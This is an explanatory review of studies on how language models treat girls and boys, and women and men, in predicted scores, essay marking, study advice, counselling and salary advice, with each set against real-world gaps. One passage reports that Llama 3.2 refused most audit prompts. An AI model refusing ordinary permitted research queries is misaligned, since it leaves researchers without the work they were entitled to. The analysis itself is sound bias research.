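| US graduates after one year, raw | Men | −18% |
| US graduates after one year, adjusted | Men | About −7% |
| US full-time workers aged 16 to 24, weekly | Men | Roughly −5% to −10% |

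## A study that asked models for both maths scores and wages

Most audits of language models cover either school results or pay. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo asked GPT-4o-mini about both, using the same names. The model gave girls higher maths scores but suggested lower pay for them, which matches the direction of the real gaps in school grades and wages. Its answers about a maths competition and about becoming a chief executive did not match the real gaps.

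### How the study worked

The researchers collected 100 first names, half girls' and half boys', and 50 surnames for each of five groups: White, Hispanic, Chinese, Indian and Thai. Combining every first name with every surname gave 5,000 full names per group. They made another 20,000 by pairing the White first names with the other groups' surnames, to see whether a Western first name changes how the model rates a student. They left out Black names because many Black Americans have surnames of European origin that are hard to tell apart from White ones.

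The researchers used four prompts. In one, they asked for "predicted math scores". In another, they asked for scores out of 150 on the AMC 10, the American Mathematics Competitions' contest for pupils in tenth grade (about age 16) and below. In the other two, they asked for suggested hourly pay for a research assistant internship and for each student's likelihood of becoming a CEO, from 0 to 10.

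The prompts gave no information about the students except their names. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo explain that other details could have obscured the effect of the name, and that they wanted to see whether bias appears before a model has any real evidence about a student. They acknowledge that no teacher grades pupils on their names alone, but argue that in a fair world a name by itself would not change anyone's expectations.

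Before running the test, the researchers expected the model to give girls higher academic scores and lower wages. They cited the review by O'Dea and colleagues, which covers grades but not pay. National pay statistics would have supported the wage prediction.

### What GPT-4o-mini answered

The table shows the model's average answer for boys and, in brackets, how much its average answer for girls differed. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

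| Names | Maths score | AMC 10 score | Hourly wage | CEO rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 (+0.9) | 135.6 (−0.4*) | $20.4 (−0.3) | 7.7 (−0.1) |
| White | 84.7 (+2.0) | 133.9 (+1.0) | $20.1 (−0.2) | 7.2 (+1.1) |
| Indian | 85.6 (+1.4) | 128.4 (−1.0) | $20.1 (−0.5) | 7.1 (−0.4) |
| Hispanic | 82.2 (+1.9) | 122.9 (+0.3) | $18.5 (−0.3) | 6.2 (+0.4) |
| Thai | 79.2 (+0.6) | 113.2 (−0.2*) | $17.9 (−0.1*) | 5.6 (+0.1*) |

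Girls got higher maths scores and lower wages than boys in all five groups, though the Thai wage gap could be chance. In the other two columns, the direction of the gender gap depends on ethnicity. In the competition, White and Hispanic girls were slightly ahead of boys, and Indian girls were slightly behind. White girls got the highest CEO rating of anyone, 8.3. Only Chinese and Indian girls got lower CEO ratings than boys from the same group, although the paper's conclusion lists girls in general among the groups at a disadvantage in leadership predictions.

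Ethnicity usually mattered much more than gender. Chinese boys' predicted scores were 8.6 points higher than Thai boys' in maths and 22.4 points higher in the competition. The model suggested paying White boys 12% more than Thai boys, but only about 1% more than White girls.

As percentages of the boys' average, the model gaps are as follows.

| Names | Maths score | AMC 10 score | Hourly wage | CEO rating |
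|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +1.0% | −0.3%* | −1.5% | −1.3% |
| White | +2.4% | +0.7% | −1.0% | +15.3% |
| Indian | +1.6% | −0.8% | −2.5% | −5.6% |
| Hispanic | +2.3% | +0.2% | −1.6% | +6.5% |
| Thai | +0.8% | −0.2%* | −0.6%* | +1.8%* |

The wage percentages are approximate because the paper rounds to the nearest ten cents. A reported gap of 20 cents could be from 15 to 25 cents, so the White gap is between about −0.7% and −1.2%.

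### Maths scores against grades and tests

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo call the first outcome a school maths score and note that the girls' lead in the model's answers matches real data. But their sample prompt asks for "math scores" and doesn't mention school or grades. The answers are mostly in the 80s and look like marks out of 100, so grades are the more natural comparison. Compared with PISA maths scores, the same answers reverse the real gap.

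The model's gaps favour girls, as real grades do, but how closely they match in size depends on which grades are used. Girls' real lead in maths and science grades is about 3.1%, and the model's gaps for the five groups are between a quarter and three quarters of that, so the model appears to understate it. The real lead in maths alone is smaller, at about 0.07 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points if marks out of 100 had a standard deviation of 12 points. The model's gaps for Chinese and Thai names would then roughly match the real one, and its gap for White names would be more than twice the real one.

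### Competition scores against real contest results

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the AMC 10, has published average scores by gender. In 2000, girls averaged 60.8 points and boys 67.5, an observed gap of −9.9% (MAA, *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000*). The contest later split into two versions, A and B, held on different dates. On version A, the gap was −5.5% in 2002 (MAA, *AMC 10/12 Grand Statistics*) and −14.8% in 2011, when girls averaged 62.2 and boys 73.0 (MAA, *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*).

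GPT-4o-mini's gaps are tiny by comparison, between −0.8% and +0.7%, so the model flattened the competition gap for every group. It put white girls one point ahead, the opposite direction to the real gap, but that lead is too small to count as a reversal.

The model also greatly overestimated everyone's score. The average on version B in 2025 was 57, according to *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds*, a guide by the tutoring firm Pengi. Even the lowest average prediction, 113.0 for Thai girls, would have earned the lower of the contest's two awards, which the guide describes as marking the top 5%. The cutoff for that award was 112.5 points on version A and 105 on version B, according to Areteem Institute's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards*.

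Far more boys than girls actually reach such high scores. Ellison and Swanson (2018), in *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, converted results from 1999 to 2007 to the scale of the AMC 12, a harder contest for older pupils. Among tenth graders, 4.0% of boys and 1.2% of girls reached 100 points on that scale, roughly 114 on the AMC 10. *Trends in Gender Disparities Among High-Achieving Students in Mathematics*, which covers more than 2.25 million contestants from 2009 to 2019, found more boys than girls in the top 5% and the top 1% every year.

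The MAA averages are not broken down by ethnicity, so they can't directly test the prediction for White girls. Evidence from harder contests points the other way. For *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Students with Exceptional Talent in Mathematical Problem Solving*, Andreescu, Gallian and colleagues compiled one to two decades of top results from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Girls made up 12% to 24% of these top performers in some countries and ethnic groups, but were underrepresented by a factor of 30 or more in others. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release on the same research, White girls born in the United States were among the groups underrepresented by that much. These students were at about the one-in-a-million level, so the results are weak evidence about a typical AMC 10 entrant, but they give no reason to expect White girls to beat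 White boys.

For Indian names, GPT-4o-mini put girls ahead of boys in maths scores but behind them in the competition. The researchers took this as a sign that the model treats Asian girls differently in competitive settings. Real students of any background show a similar switch, and not only in contests. In Chile, *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) found that women had better school grades than men throughout the distribution, but averaged 562 points to men's 597 on the high-stakes maths exam. The switch for Indian names is therefore realistic in direction, and the lead for White girls in the competition is the result that needs explaining.

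### Wages against real pay gaps

The model's wage gaps are in the same direction as the real one but much smaller. Full-time women in the United States earn 16.4% less per week than men, while GPT-4o-mini suggested 0.6% to 2.5% less per hour for girls than for boys. For White names, the model's gap is about 6% of the real one. At these wages, over a ten-week, full-time internship, a White girl would earn about $80 less than a White boy, out of roughly $8,000, and an Indian girl would earn $200 less than an Indian boy.

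A closer match for a student internship is the gap among full-time workers aged 16 to 24, which is roughly 5% to 10%. The model still understates this gap. Its own gap is 10% to 20% as large for White names and 25% to 50% as large for Indian names. The best comparison would be the raw gap among research interns, but there is no good figure for it. If most universities pay all their interns a fixed rate, the real gap may be close to zero, and even a gap of 20 cents an hour in the model's answers would exaggerate it.

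In Corinne Moss-Racusin's experiment, science professors recommended pay for a similar job, laboratory manager, and their figures were 12.3% lower for women than for men. GPT-4o-mini's gap for White names was about a twelfth of that. This may be the fairest comparison, since the professors were also recommending pay rather than predicting it.

### CEO ratings against real companies

In 2025 women ran about 11% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If equal numbers of girls and boys grow up to compete for such jobs, a girl's chance at today's rates is nearly 90% lower than a boy's. GPT-4o-mini reversed this gap for White and Hispanic girls, rating them above boys. It rated Chinese and Indian girls slightly below boys, a much smaller gap than the real one.

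Only the direction of the differences is worth comparing here. A rating of 7.2 out of 10 can't be a probability, because hardly any students become chief executives, and a 15% difference between ratings doesn't mean a 15% difference in chances. The prompt also asks about posts that today's pupils would reach decades from now, when more women may hold them, but women would have to outnumber men for White girls' higher rating to be accurate.

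Part of White girls' 1.1-point lead in CEO ratings could also reflect age rather than gender, if their 50 names sounded older than the 50 White boys' names. *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested six models with 117 American names and found that the models favoured older-sounding names for senior roles. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo mention that names can signal age, but they did not measure it. They kept their list private because some names are rare enough to identify individuals, though other researchers can request it.

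The table below sets each of GPT-4o-mini's outcomes against the benchmarks.

| Outcome | Model gap, range over five groups | Observed gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score, against maths and science grades | +0.8% to +2.4% | +3.1%; smaller for maths alone | Right direction, size uncertain |
| Maths score, against PISA maths | +0.8% to +2.4% | About −2.8% | Reverses |
| AMC 10 score | −0.8% to +0.7% | −5.5% to −14.8% | Flattens |
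| Hourly wage, against young full-time workers | −0.6% to −2.5% | Roughly −5% to −10% | Understates |
| Hourly wage, against all full-time workers | −0.6% to −2.5% | −16.4% | Understates, nearly flat |
| CEO rating | −5.6% to +15.3% | Strongly negative | Reverses for White and Hispanic names, otherwise nearly flat |

### Llama 3.2

The researchers also tried the prompts on Meta's Llama 3.2, which refused most requests other than those for competition scores and wages. The girls' higher maths scores therefore come from GPT-4o-mini alone. The table uses the same layout as before, with percentages added.

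| Names | AMC 10 score | Model gap | Hourly wage | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91.1 (+2.1*) | +2.3% | $18.1 (+0.1*) | +0.6% |
| White | 94.7 (−3.2) | −3.4% | $19.8 (−1.2) | −6.1% |
| Indian | 95.4 (−1.1*) | −1.2% | $19.6 (−1.4) | −7.1% |
| Hispanic | 88.7 (−1.6*) | −1.8% | $18.7 (−1.0) | −5.3% |
| Thai | 84.5 (+0.2*) | +0.2% | $17.2 (−0.7) | −4.1% |

Except for Chinese names, Llama 3.2's wage gaps were three to seven times as large as GPT-4o-mini's. They roughly mirror the real gap among young full-time workers, which GPT-4o-mini understates.

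For the competition, GPT-4o-mini predicted a one-point lead for White girls, while Llama 3.2 predicted a deficit of 3.2 points. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo call this deficit a strong bias against White girls. It is smaller than the real competition gap, but it is the closest either model came to that gap in the main tests. Llama 3.2's predicted scores were also too high, but less so than GPT-4o-mini's.

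Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not report how often Llama 3.2 refused to answer. If it refused more often for some kinds of name, the remaining answers would not represent the whole list. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also do not say which of the model's four sizes they used, and the largest has about 90 times as many parameters as the smallest.

### Two tables that disagree

The paper gives two considerably different sets of maths and competition scores for GPT-4o-mini, one in the main results and one in the test of Western first names. White girls lead in maths by 2.0 points in the main results and by 3.8 in the names test. The larger lead is 4.7% of the boys' average, so the model exaggerates the 3.1% gap in maths and science grades in the names test but understates it in the main results.

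| Names | Maths, main results | Maths, second set | AMC 10, main results | AMC 10, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.4* | −0.7 |
| White | +2.0 | +3.8 | +1.0 | +0.3* |
| Indian | +1.4 | +2.8 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | +1.9 | +3.5 | +0.3 | −0.3* |
| Thai | +0.6 | +1.7 | −0.2* | −2.0 |

Girls lead in maths in every row of both sets. In the competition, White girls' lead shrinks from one set to the other and could then be due to chance, so there is only weak evidence that the model predicts better competition results for White girls than for White boys. Hispanic girls' small lead in the competition becomes a small deficit, and Indian girls trail in both sets.

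The boys' averages moved even more. White boys' competition score fell by 11 points, from 133.9 to 122.8, although the gender gap in that group was one point at most. Thai boys' score rose by almost 9 points. The bootstrap errors would not capture such shifts, because they measure variation within one set of answers, not between two sets.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not explain the differences, but the wording of the prompts may have caused them. The sample prompts ask for scores for "the following students" or "these students", so the model apparently rated several people in one reply. A student's score could then depend on who else was in the list, and the second set of results added 20,000 mixed names. The order of the names may matter too. When Bhetwal and colleagues asked models to choose between names, order affected the choice more than gender did. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo do not report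 how many names were in each prompt or whether they shuffled them. Asking about one student at a time would remove both problems.

### How much evidence 45,000 names provide

The number of full names makes the study look more precise than it is. Only the first name indicates gender, and each group has just 50 girls' and 50 boys' first names. Emily Walker and Emily Clark, for example, together provide only one test of how the model responds to "Emily".

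Suppose that the model's average maths score varies between first names of the same gender with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error, a measure of how far the gender gap could stray by chance, depends on how many names count as independent:

- 50 first names per gender: √(2 × 2² ÷ 50) = 0.40 points
- 2,500 full names per gender: √(2 × 2² ÷ 2,500) = 0.06 points

The second calculation makes the result look seven times as precise as it is. With the correct standard error of 0.40, White girls' lead of 2.0 points would still be far too large to be due to chance, but Thai girls' lead of 0.6 could be. A bootstrap avoids the error if it redraws first names and keeps all of each name's surnames with it. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo report 1,000 redraws but do not mention grouping the names this way, so some of the results they describe as significant may not be significant.

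The overall directions are more reliable than the individual figures. Each group has its own list of first names, so the five groups are nearly five separate tests. Girls got higher maths scores and lower wages in all five. If gender made no difference, each of those results would occur about once in 32 tries.

### Some first names are weaker gender cues

The results for mixed names raise doubts about the differences between ethnic groups. In the second set of results, girls with Chinese first names led boys by only 0.7 points in maths. The lead rose to 3.1 points when the researchers paired Chinese surnames with White first names, and White first names gave a lead of 3.1 to 3.8 points whatever the surname. Llama 3.2's wages show the same pattern. Girls with Chinese first names got 10 cents more than boys, a difference that could be chance, but girls with White first names and Chinese surnames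 got $1.10 less than boys.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western first name helps Asian girls escape stereotypes of Asian women as passive and quiet. A simpler possibility is that the models often can't infer gender from a Chinese or Thai name. Native speakers checked the gender of every name, but a Chinese name often indicates gender through its characters, which are lost in the Latin alphabet. A model that can't infer gender will give girls and boys similar scores.

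The figures for Chinese surnames fit this explanation better. Replacing Chinese first names with White ones raised girls' maths scores by only 0.3 points and lowered boys' by 2.1, so most of the change came from boys. The figures for Thai surnames fit less well, since both girls' and boys' scores rose. Asking each model to guess the gender of every name would help settle the question. Until then, the small gaps for Chinese and Thai names are weak evidence that the models treat girls with those names more equally.

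### The source of the names and the age of the models

Many of the names came from lists of national delegates to academic and music competitions, and the rest were among the most common names in population databases. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge that delegates tend to come from richer families. They expect this to affect all ethnic groups about equally, but comparing girls and boys also requires it to affect both sexes equally. They do not report how many girls' and boys' names came from each source. If more of the boys' names came from competition lists, for example, part of any gender gap could reflect social class.

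OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.2 two months later. Both companies have since replaced them with far more capable models. The results are good evidence that a widely used model could favour girls in one answer and boys in another, but not that current models do.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) ran a follow-up study, *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, that could have tested whether the gender gaps replicate. Their regressions included gender, but they published results only for ethnicity. The study collected 900,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, using names from nine ethnic groups. It asked about one person at a time, in English, Chinese and Thai, and again requested competition maths scores. GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the ethnic groups changed when the names were in Chinese or Thai script instead of the Latin alphabet,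 while DeepSeek-V3's barely changed.

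## How models judge girls and boys as students

GPT-4o-mini predicted higher maths scores for girls from their names alone. Several models were also more likely to accept an answer as correct when the user was a woman, and they wrote warmer comments on girls' essays. But models do not favour girls in every school task. GPT-4o treated girls and boys almost equally when it scored real essays without any mention of gender, and small open models recommended engineering courses to men and social policy to women.

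Real grades and test scores are the right comparison for a model's forecasts of how well pupils will do, but not for the marks it gives, because two pupils who hand in the same essay should get the same mark. The correct gap between a girl and a boy with the same essay is zero, even if girls write better essays on average. A model that added half a mark for a girl's name would count girls' lead twice, once in the quality of the writing and once in the name. For advice about what to study, there is no correct gap to compare against.

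### Marks for the same work

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model judges an answer differently depending on who gives it. They used 1,800 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of 18 subjects, from MMLU, a standard test of models' knowledge. In each prompt, a user described as male or female gave an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the model could reply only "Yes" or "No". They ran the test once with right answers and once with wrong ones. The full study covered five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

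Every statistically significant difference favoured women, including in how often models accepted wrong answers. This suggests leniency, because judging women's answers more accurately could explain accepting more of their right answers but not more of their wrong ones. The leniency is not much of an advantage, since a student who is told that a wrong answer is right learns something false.

The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, but chance alone would have favoured men about as often as women. They chart the sizes of the differences but discuss only their direction. They did not describe the users as pupils, so the result may not apply in a classroom.

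Little evidence suggests that the leniency reflects an expectation that women know more. In another experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues told the models to answer as a man, a woman or a member of some other group. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between these roles showed a significant difference in accuracy, and only 2 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The leniency could also come from a general preference for women. When Bhetwal and colleagues had models choose between names, with no marking involved, the models tended to pick the less stereotypically male name.

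The best evidence on essay marks comes from the work of real students. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and compared its scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, with those of trained human raters. The human score serves as the measure of an essay's quality, so girls and boys don't need to have written identical essays. If GPT-4o favoured girls, its scores would exceed the human ones by more for girls than for boys.

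Most comparisons showed no significant gender difference. Where one appeared, gender explained less than 1% of the variation in GPT-4o's errors. The errors were slightly larger for girls, by about 0.06 points, but a score can be wrong in either direction, so this does not mean that girls got lower scores.

However, the scoring prompt did not mention the writer's gender. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in separate sessions to guess it from the essay, the model gave a definite answer for only about 8% of essays, and 92% of those answers were correct. The near-zero gap is good evidence that GPT-4o marks girls' and boys' writing much as human raters do, but we can infer little from it about how the model would score an essay with a name like "Emily" at the top.

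Giving a model the same essays under girls' and boys' names would show whether gender affects its marks. Melissa Warr ran a similar experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, giving it identical writing with different descriptions of the student. According to a review, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), the marks changed with the student's race, social class and schooling. The review's account of the results does not mention gender.

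### Comments on essays

Written feedback gives a model more room to treat girls and boys differently. *Marked Pedagogies*, a Stanford study (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) comment as a teacher would on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. The prompt described the student as female, as male, or not at all, and the researchers compared the words in the comments.

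Words such as "love", "wonderful", "appreciate" and "empathy" appeared more often in comments for girls, while "explain", "specific", "proofread" and "data" appeared more often in comments for boys. One model's comment to a girl read, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" A comment from another model suggested that volunteering could benefit "girls like us". Based on these word patterns and their reading of the comments, Tan and her co-authors concluded that girls received more praise and less constructive criticism than boys for the same essays.

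The difference is real but small. The 20 words most typical of girls' comments made up about 6.7% of the words the researchers counted when the prompt described the student as female, and 5.7% when it described the student as male. By comparison, the 20 words most typical of comments on unmotivated students rose from 5.8% to 10.1% when the prompt described the student as unmotivated. The one-point gender gap is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 20 words from the same comments they used to measure the gap, so chance differences would have contributed to it.

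When Tan and colleagues replaced the explicit statements with names, the effects were weaker and less consistent. The top words also varied with the essay topic. For gender and race, the lists for the two topics shared only 24% to 38% of their words.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) measured how much six models' feedback on 600 essays changed when gender cues changed. In one experiment, the prompt said that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. In the other, the prompt didn't state the writer's gender, and the researchers swapped gendered words in the essay, such as "he" and "she".

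They compared two comments by converting each into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the distance between the lists. The table shows the effect sizes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Writer described as a boy or a girl | Male words in essay made female | Female words in essay made male |
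|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.01* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.00* |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.02* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00* | 0.29 | 0.03* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.00* | 0.28 | −0.03* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00* | 0.29 | 0.00* |

Stating the writer's gender changed the feedback from three models and made no detectable difference to the other three. Swapping male words for female ones changed the feedback from all six, while the opposite swap changed none. Du and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a bias built into the models. But the two swaps used different sets of essays, and swapping words distorts some essays more than others. One pupil wrote about the Seagoing Cowboys, who looked after livestock on ships to Europe after the Second World War. The swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls", and a model might comment differently because the essay was now historically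 inaccurate. The swapped words also often referred to people in the essay rather than to its author.

The distance between versions of feedback doesn't show which was better for the student, so the researchers also read and counted words in samples of feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. Like the Stanford team, they found a warmer and more personal tone towards girls. They also argue that the models gave girls more orders and boys more freedom to choose how to revise, but the evidence for this is weak. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, their measure of supportive wording was 28 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated, so Emily's score was closer to John's than to Alex's. In the Stanford word lists, the tentative words "consider" and "may" were more common for girls and "try" was more common for boys, which suggests the opposite of what the researchers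 argue.

### Advice on what to study

Advice that turns a girl away from a career harms her far more than a warm comment on an essay. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) to recommend master's programmes. They created 360 student profiles by combining three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities, and sent each prompt ten times. The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, and women towards social policy and development studies. Women still received many social-policy suggestions even when the prompt said they had a strong record in engineering.

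The researchers also scored how well the recommended programmes matched the student's interests, from 0 for no shared subject areas to 1 for a perfect match. Women's average scores were lower than men's in all three models:

| Model | Women | Men | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.445 | 0.513 | −13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.687 | 0.785 | −13% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.717 | 0.790 | −9% |

The steering was much less visible when the prompt gave only the student's gender, without class or nationality. Mistral then most often recommended computer science to both women and men. Llama most often recommended data science to women and computer science to men, and Gemma most often recommended a form of business administration to both. Recommendations further down the lists may still differ, but gender alone does not seem to explain the full result.

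Other studies also suggest that the prompt matters. In Due, Das and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ChatGPT suggested careers to users with typical girls' or boys' names, and the share in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) differed greatly between the two groups. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined career essays written by a model. When the prompt was deliberately biased, 93.5% of essays about female students gave them stereotypically female occupations. With a neutral prompt, the model treated the sexes alike, and its essays leaned towards stereotypically male roles.

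When models steer women away from engineering, they do mirror real choices. Maragkou's *Tracing the Origins of Gender Bias in Teacher Grading* reports that, among university applicants in England from 2017 to 2019, girls made up 21% of those who took physics and 80% of those who took sociology at A-level, the exams at the end of school. But the girls who took physics scored on average only a twentieth of a grade lower than the boys. So likely attainment doesn't justify a model recommending fewer physics-based courses to a girl with good physics results.

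### Expectations in school counselling

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as an experienced school counsellor. The models answered multiple-choice questions about invented students, such as how likely a student was to succeed or what kind of college to recommend. Each answer counted as a score from 1 to 4. The descriptions were identical except for a label giving the student's race and gender, social class or immigrant background, and a control version said only "a student". The study collected 243,000 answers.

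Gender always appeared together with race, so there is no overall result for girls and boys. The results the researchers highlight mostly favour girls. When the prompt gave only the label, African American girls scored 0.37 points above the control in college counselling, and Asian girls 0.36. Hispanic boys scored 0.36 points below the control for extracurricular activities and 0.28 below it on whether they belonged in a gifted programme.

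Girls and boys were each compared with an unlabelled student, so the gender gap is the girls' difference minus the boys' difference within the same racial group and situation. For a meeting with parents, Asian girls scored 0.51 points above the unlabelled student and Asian boys 0.46 above, a gender gap of only 0.05 points.

The researchers also compared the models with documented human biases, but only for class and race, so the audit can't show whether the models mirror teachers' gender bias. The models expected less of poorer students, as teachers did in earlier studies, but unlike those teachers they rated African American students above the control in college counselling.

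The study shows that labels affect scores less, on average, when the prompt includes concrete facts about the student. With vague descriptions, the scores for labelled students differed from the control by an average of 0.19 points, whether higher or lower. With concrete facts such as grades and attendance, the difference fell to 0.07. For labels that combined race and gender, it fell from 0.15 with no information beyond the label to 0.06 with average grades and attendance. GPT-4o-mini's lead for girls in maths might therefore shrink if the prompt included a pupil's school record. This may not happen with every model, since DeepSeek Reasoner's bias did not decrease when it had concrete facts.

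### Checking predictions against exam results

Nobody can check whether the models' expectations of invented students were right, because those students never sit an exam. English schools provide a much better test of predicted grades, since students there apply to university months before their A-level exams, using grades their teachers predict. Maragkou compared 722,353 of these predictions with the grade the same student later achieved in the same subject.

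The table shows girls' average minus boys' average, where one point is a full grade, such as from a B to an A.

| Subject | Predicted by teachers | Achieved in exams |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Physics | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Chemistry | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| English literature | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| History | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Geography | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Psychology | +0.29 | +0.37 |

Teachers expected girls to do slightly better than boys in maths and physics, but girls did slightly worse. GPT-4o-mini makes the same error in maths if its predictions are compared with PISA scores, so language models are not alone in predicting that girls will do better in maths.

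Averages can hide what happens to individuals, so Maragkou also compared girls and boys who went on to achieve the same grade. In simplified form, her regression was:

predicted grade = a + r × achieved grade + b × girl + other factors + error

Here b is how much higher a grade teachers predicted for a girl than for a boy with the same exam result. It averaged 0.09 grades in STEM subjects and 0.13 in the others. Teachers can't overpredict a student who gets the top grade, but they overpredicted those who got the lowest pass by three grades on average. Without holding the achieved grade constant, a gender gap could therefore arise merely because one sex had more students with low grades.

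The result changed when Maragkou also held constant the students' results in their best eight subjects at age 16, which she used as a measure of general ability. Girls had done better in these exams, especially those who went on to study STEM subjects. Among students with similar earlier results and the same A-level grade, the gap nearly disappeared in three of the five non-STEM subjects. It reversed in STEM subjects other than physics, with teachers predicting lower grades for girls than for boys. In physics there was no significant difference. Teachers may have been rewarding girls for a strong overall record while expecting slightly less of them in science and maths than of boys with the same record.

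Official guidance tells teachers to be optimistic when predicting grades, so predictions are not pure forecasts, and about 60% were too high. A gap in predictions between girls and boys with the same result can also arise because the best possible guess from incomplete information relies partly on each group's average. Students in the stronger group are then predicted higher grades than students in the other group who end up with the same result. This can't explain girls' advantage in predicted maths grades, because their maths exam results were lower on average. The advantage also persisted in classes where boys had outperformed girls in the previous two years.

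No published study appears to have compared a language model's forecasts with students' actual results by gender. Yang's team compared how GPT-4o and human raters judged the quality of finished essays, not how well they predicted future results. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) used real students' marks, but its predictions came from conventional statistical models. *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction* (2025) found a 9% gap between male and female admission rates, but GPT-4 only rated artificial personal statements in that system, and its ratings were one of several inputs.

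A proper test would give a model real pupils' school records and ask it to forecast their exam grades. Comparing the forecasts made under each pupil's real gender with the actual results would show whether the model is equally accurate for girls and boys. Researchers could also run a name-swap audit on the same records, which would show how much of any gap comes from the name. This audit is impossible with teachers because they know each pupil as either a girl or a boy.

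## Salary estimates and pay advice for women and men

Language models usually suggest lower pay for women than for men, but the size of the gap depends on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised women to ask for almost $16,000 a year less than equally qualified men. Models estimating salaries from matched résumés estimated 1% to 3% less for women than for men, and three of four models that invented the workers themselves typically gave both sexes the same salary. These studies used different models, so the type of request can't explain all of the variation.

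### Advice on what salary to ask for

Born and colleagues studied pay advice in two experiments with 86,000 queries. The first experiment used open-ended prompts modelled on how managers had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each of its 6,000 queries described a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, negotiating for a job as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Men got higher salary targets than women for every combination of job and age, by $2,408 on average.

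In the second experiment, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and used first names and pronouns to signal gender. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models, and all four recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in between. The average difference was $5,820, but without Claude it would be about $2,450, close to the result of the first experiment.

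If the men's salary targets were between $150,000 and $200,000, which is plausible for such jobs, the women's targets were about 1% lower for Llama, 8% to 11% lower for Claude and 3% to 4% lower on average. Because the candidates were equally qualified, the benchmark is Blau and Kahn's adjusted gap, in which women earn 8.4% less than men. Claude roughly mirrors that gap, and Llama greatly understates it.

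The models also recommended narrower salary ranges to women. Claude's ranges were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. If the target sits in the middle of the range, the top of Claude's range was about $19,400 lower for women than for men.

Older models also gave women lower figures when asked a much shorter question. In the salary experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues, the user stated a sex and asked what salary to request as an opening offer for a job in Denver in 2024. The job was a junior or senior "Specialist" in one of five fields, such as law or medicine, and the model could reply only with a dollar figure. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. The models suggested substantially lower salaries for women for some jobs, but the gap varied too much between jobs to summarize as one percentage.

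Their headline count of 111 significant differences in 400 comparisons is weak evidence about gender, because only 40 of the comparisons were between women and men. Most were between ethnic groups or between types of migrant. The researchers also combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests, which suggests that disadvantages add up but doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

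Few people would mention their sex when asking about a salary, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant with memory of earlier conversations often already has this information.

### Advice on what else to negotiate

The models also gave women and men different priorities for negotiating terms other than salary, such as hours, leave, shares and duties. In the first experiment by Born and colleagues, standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often for both sexes. But 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

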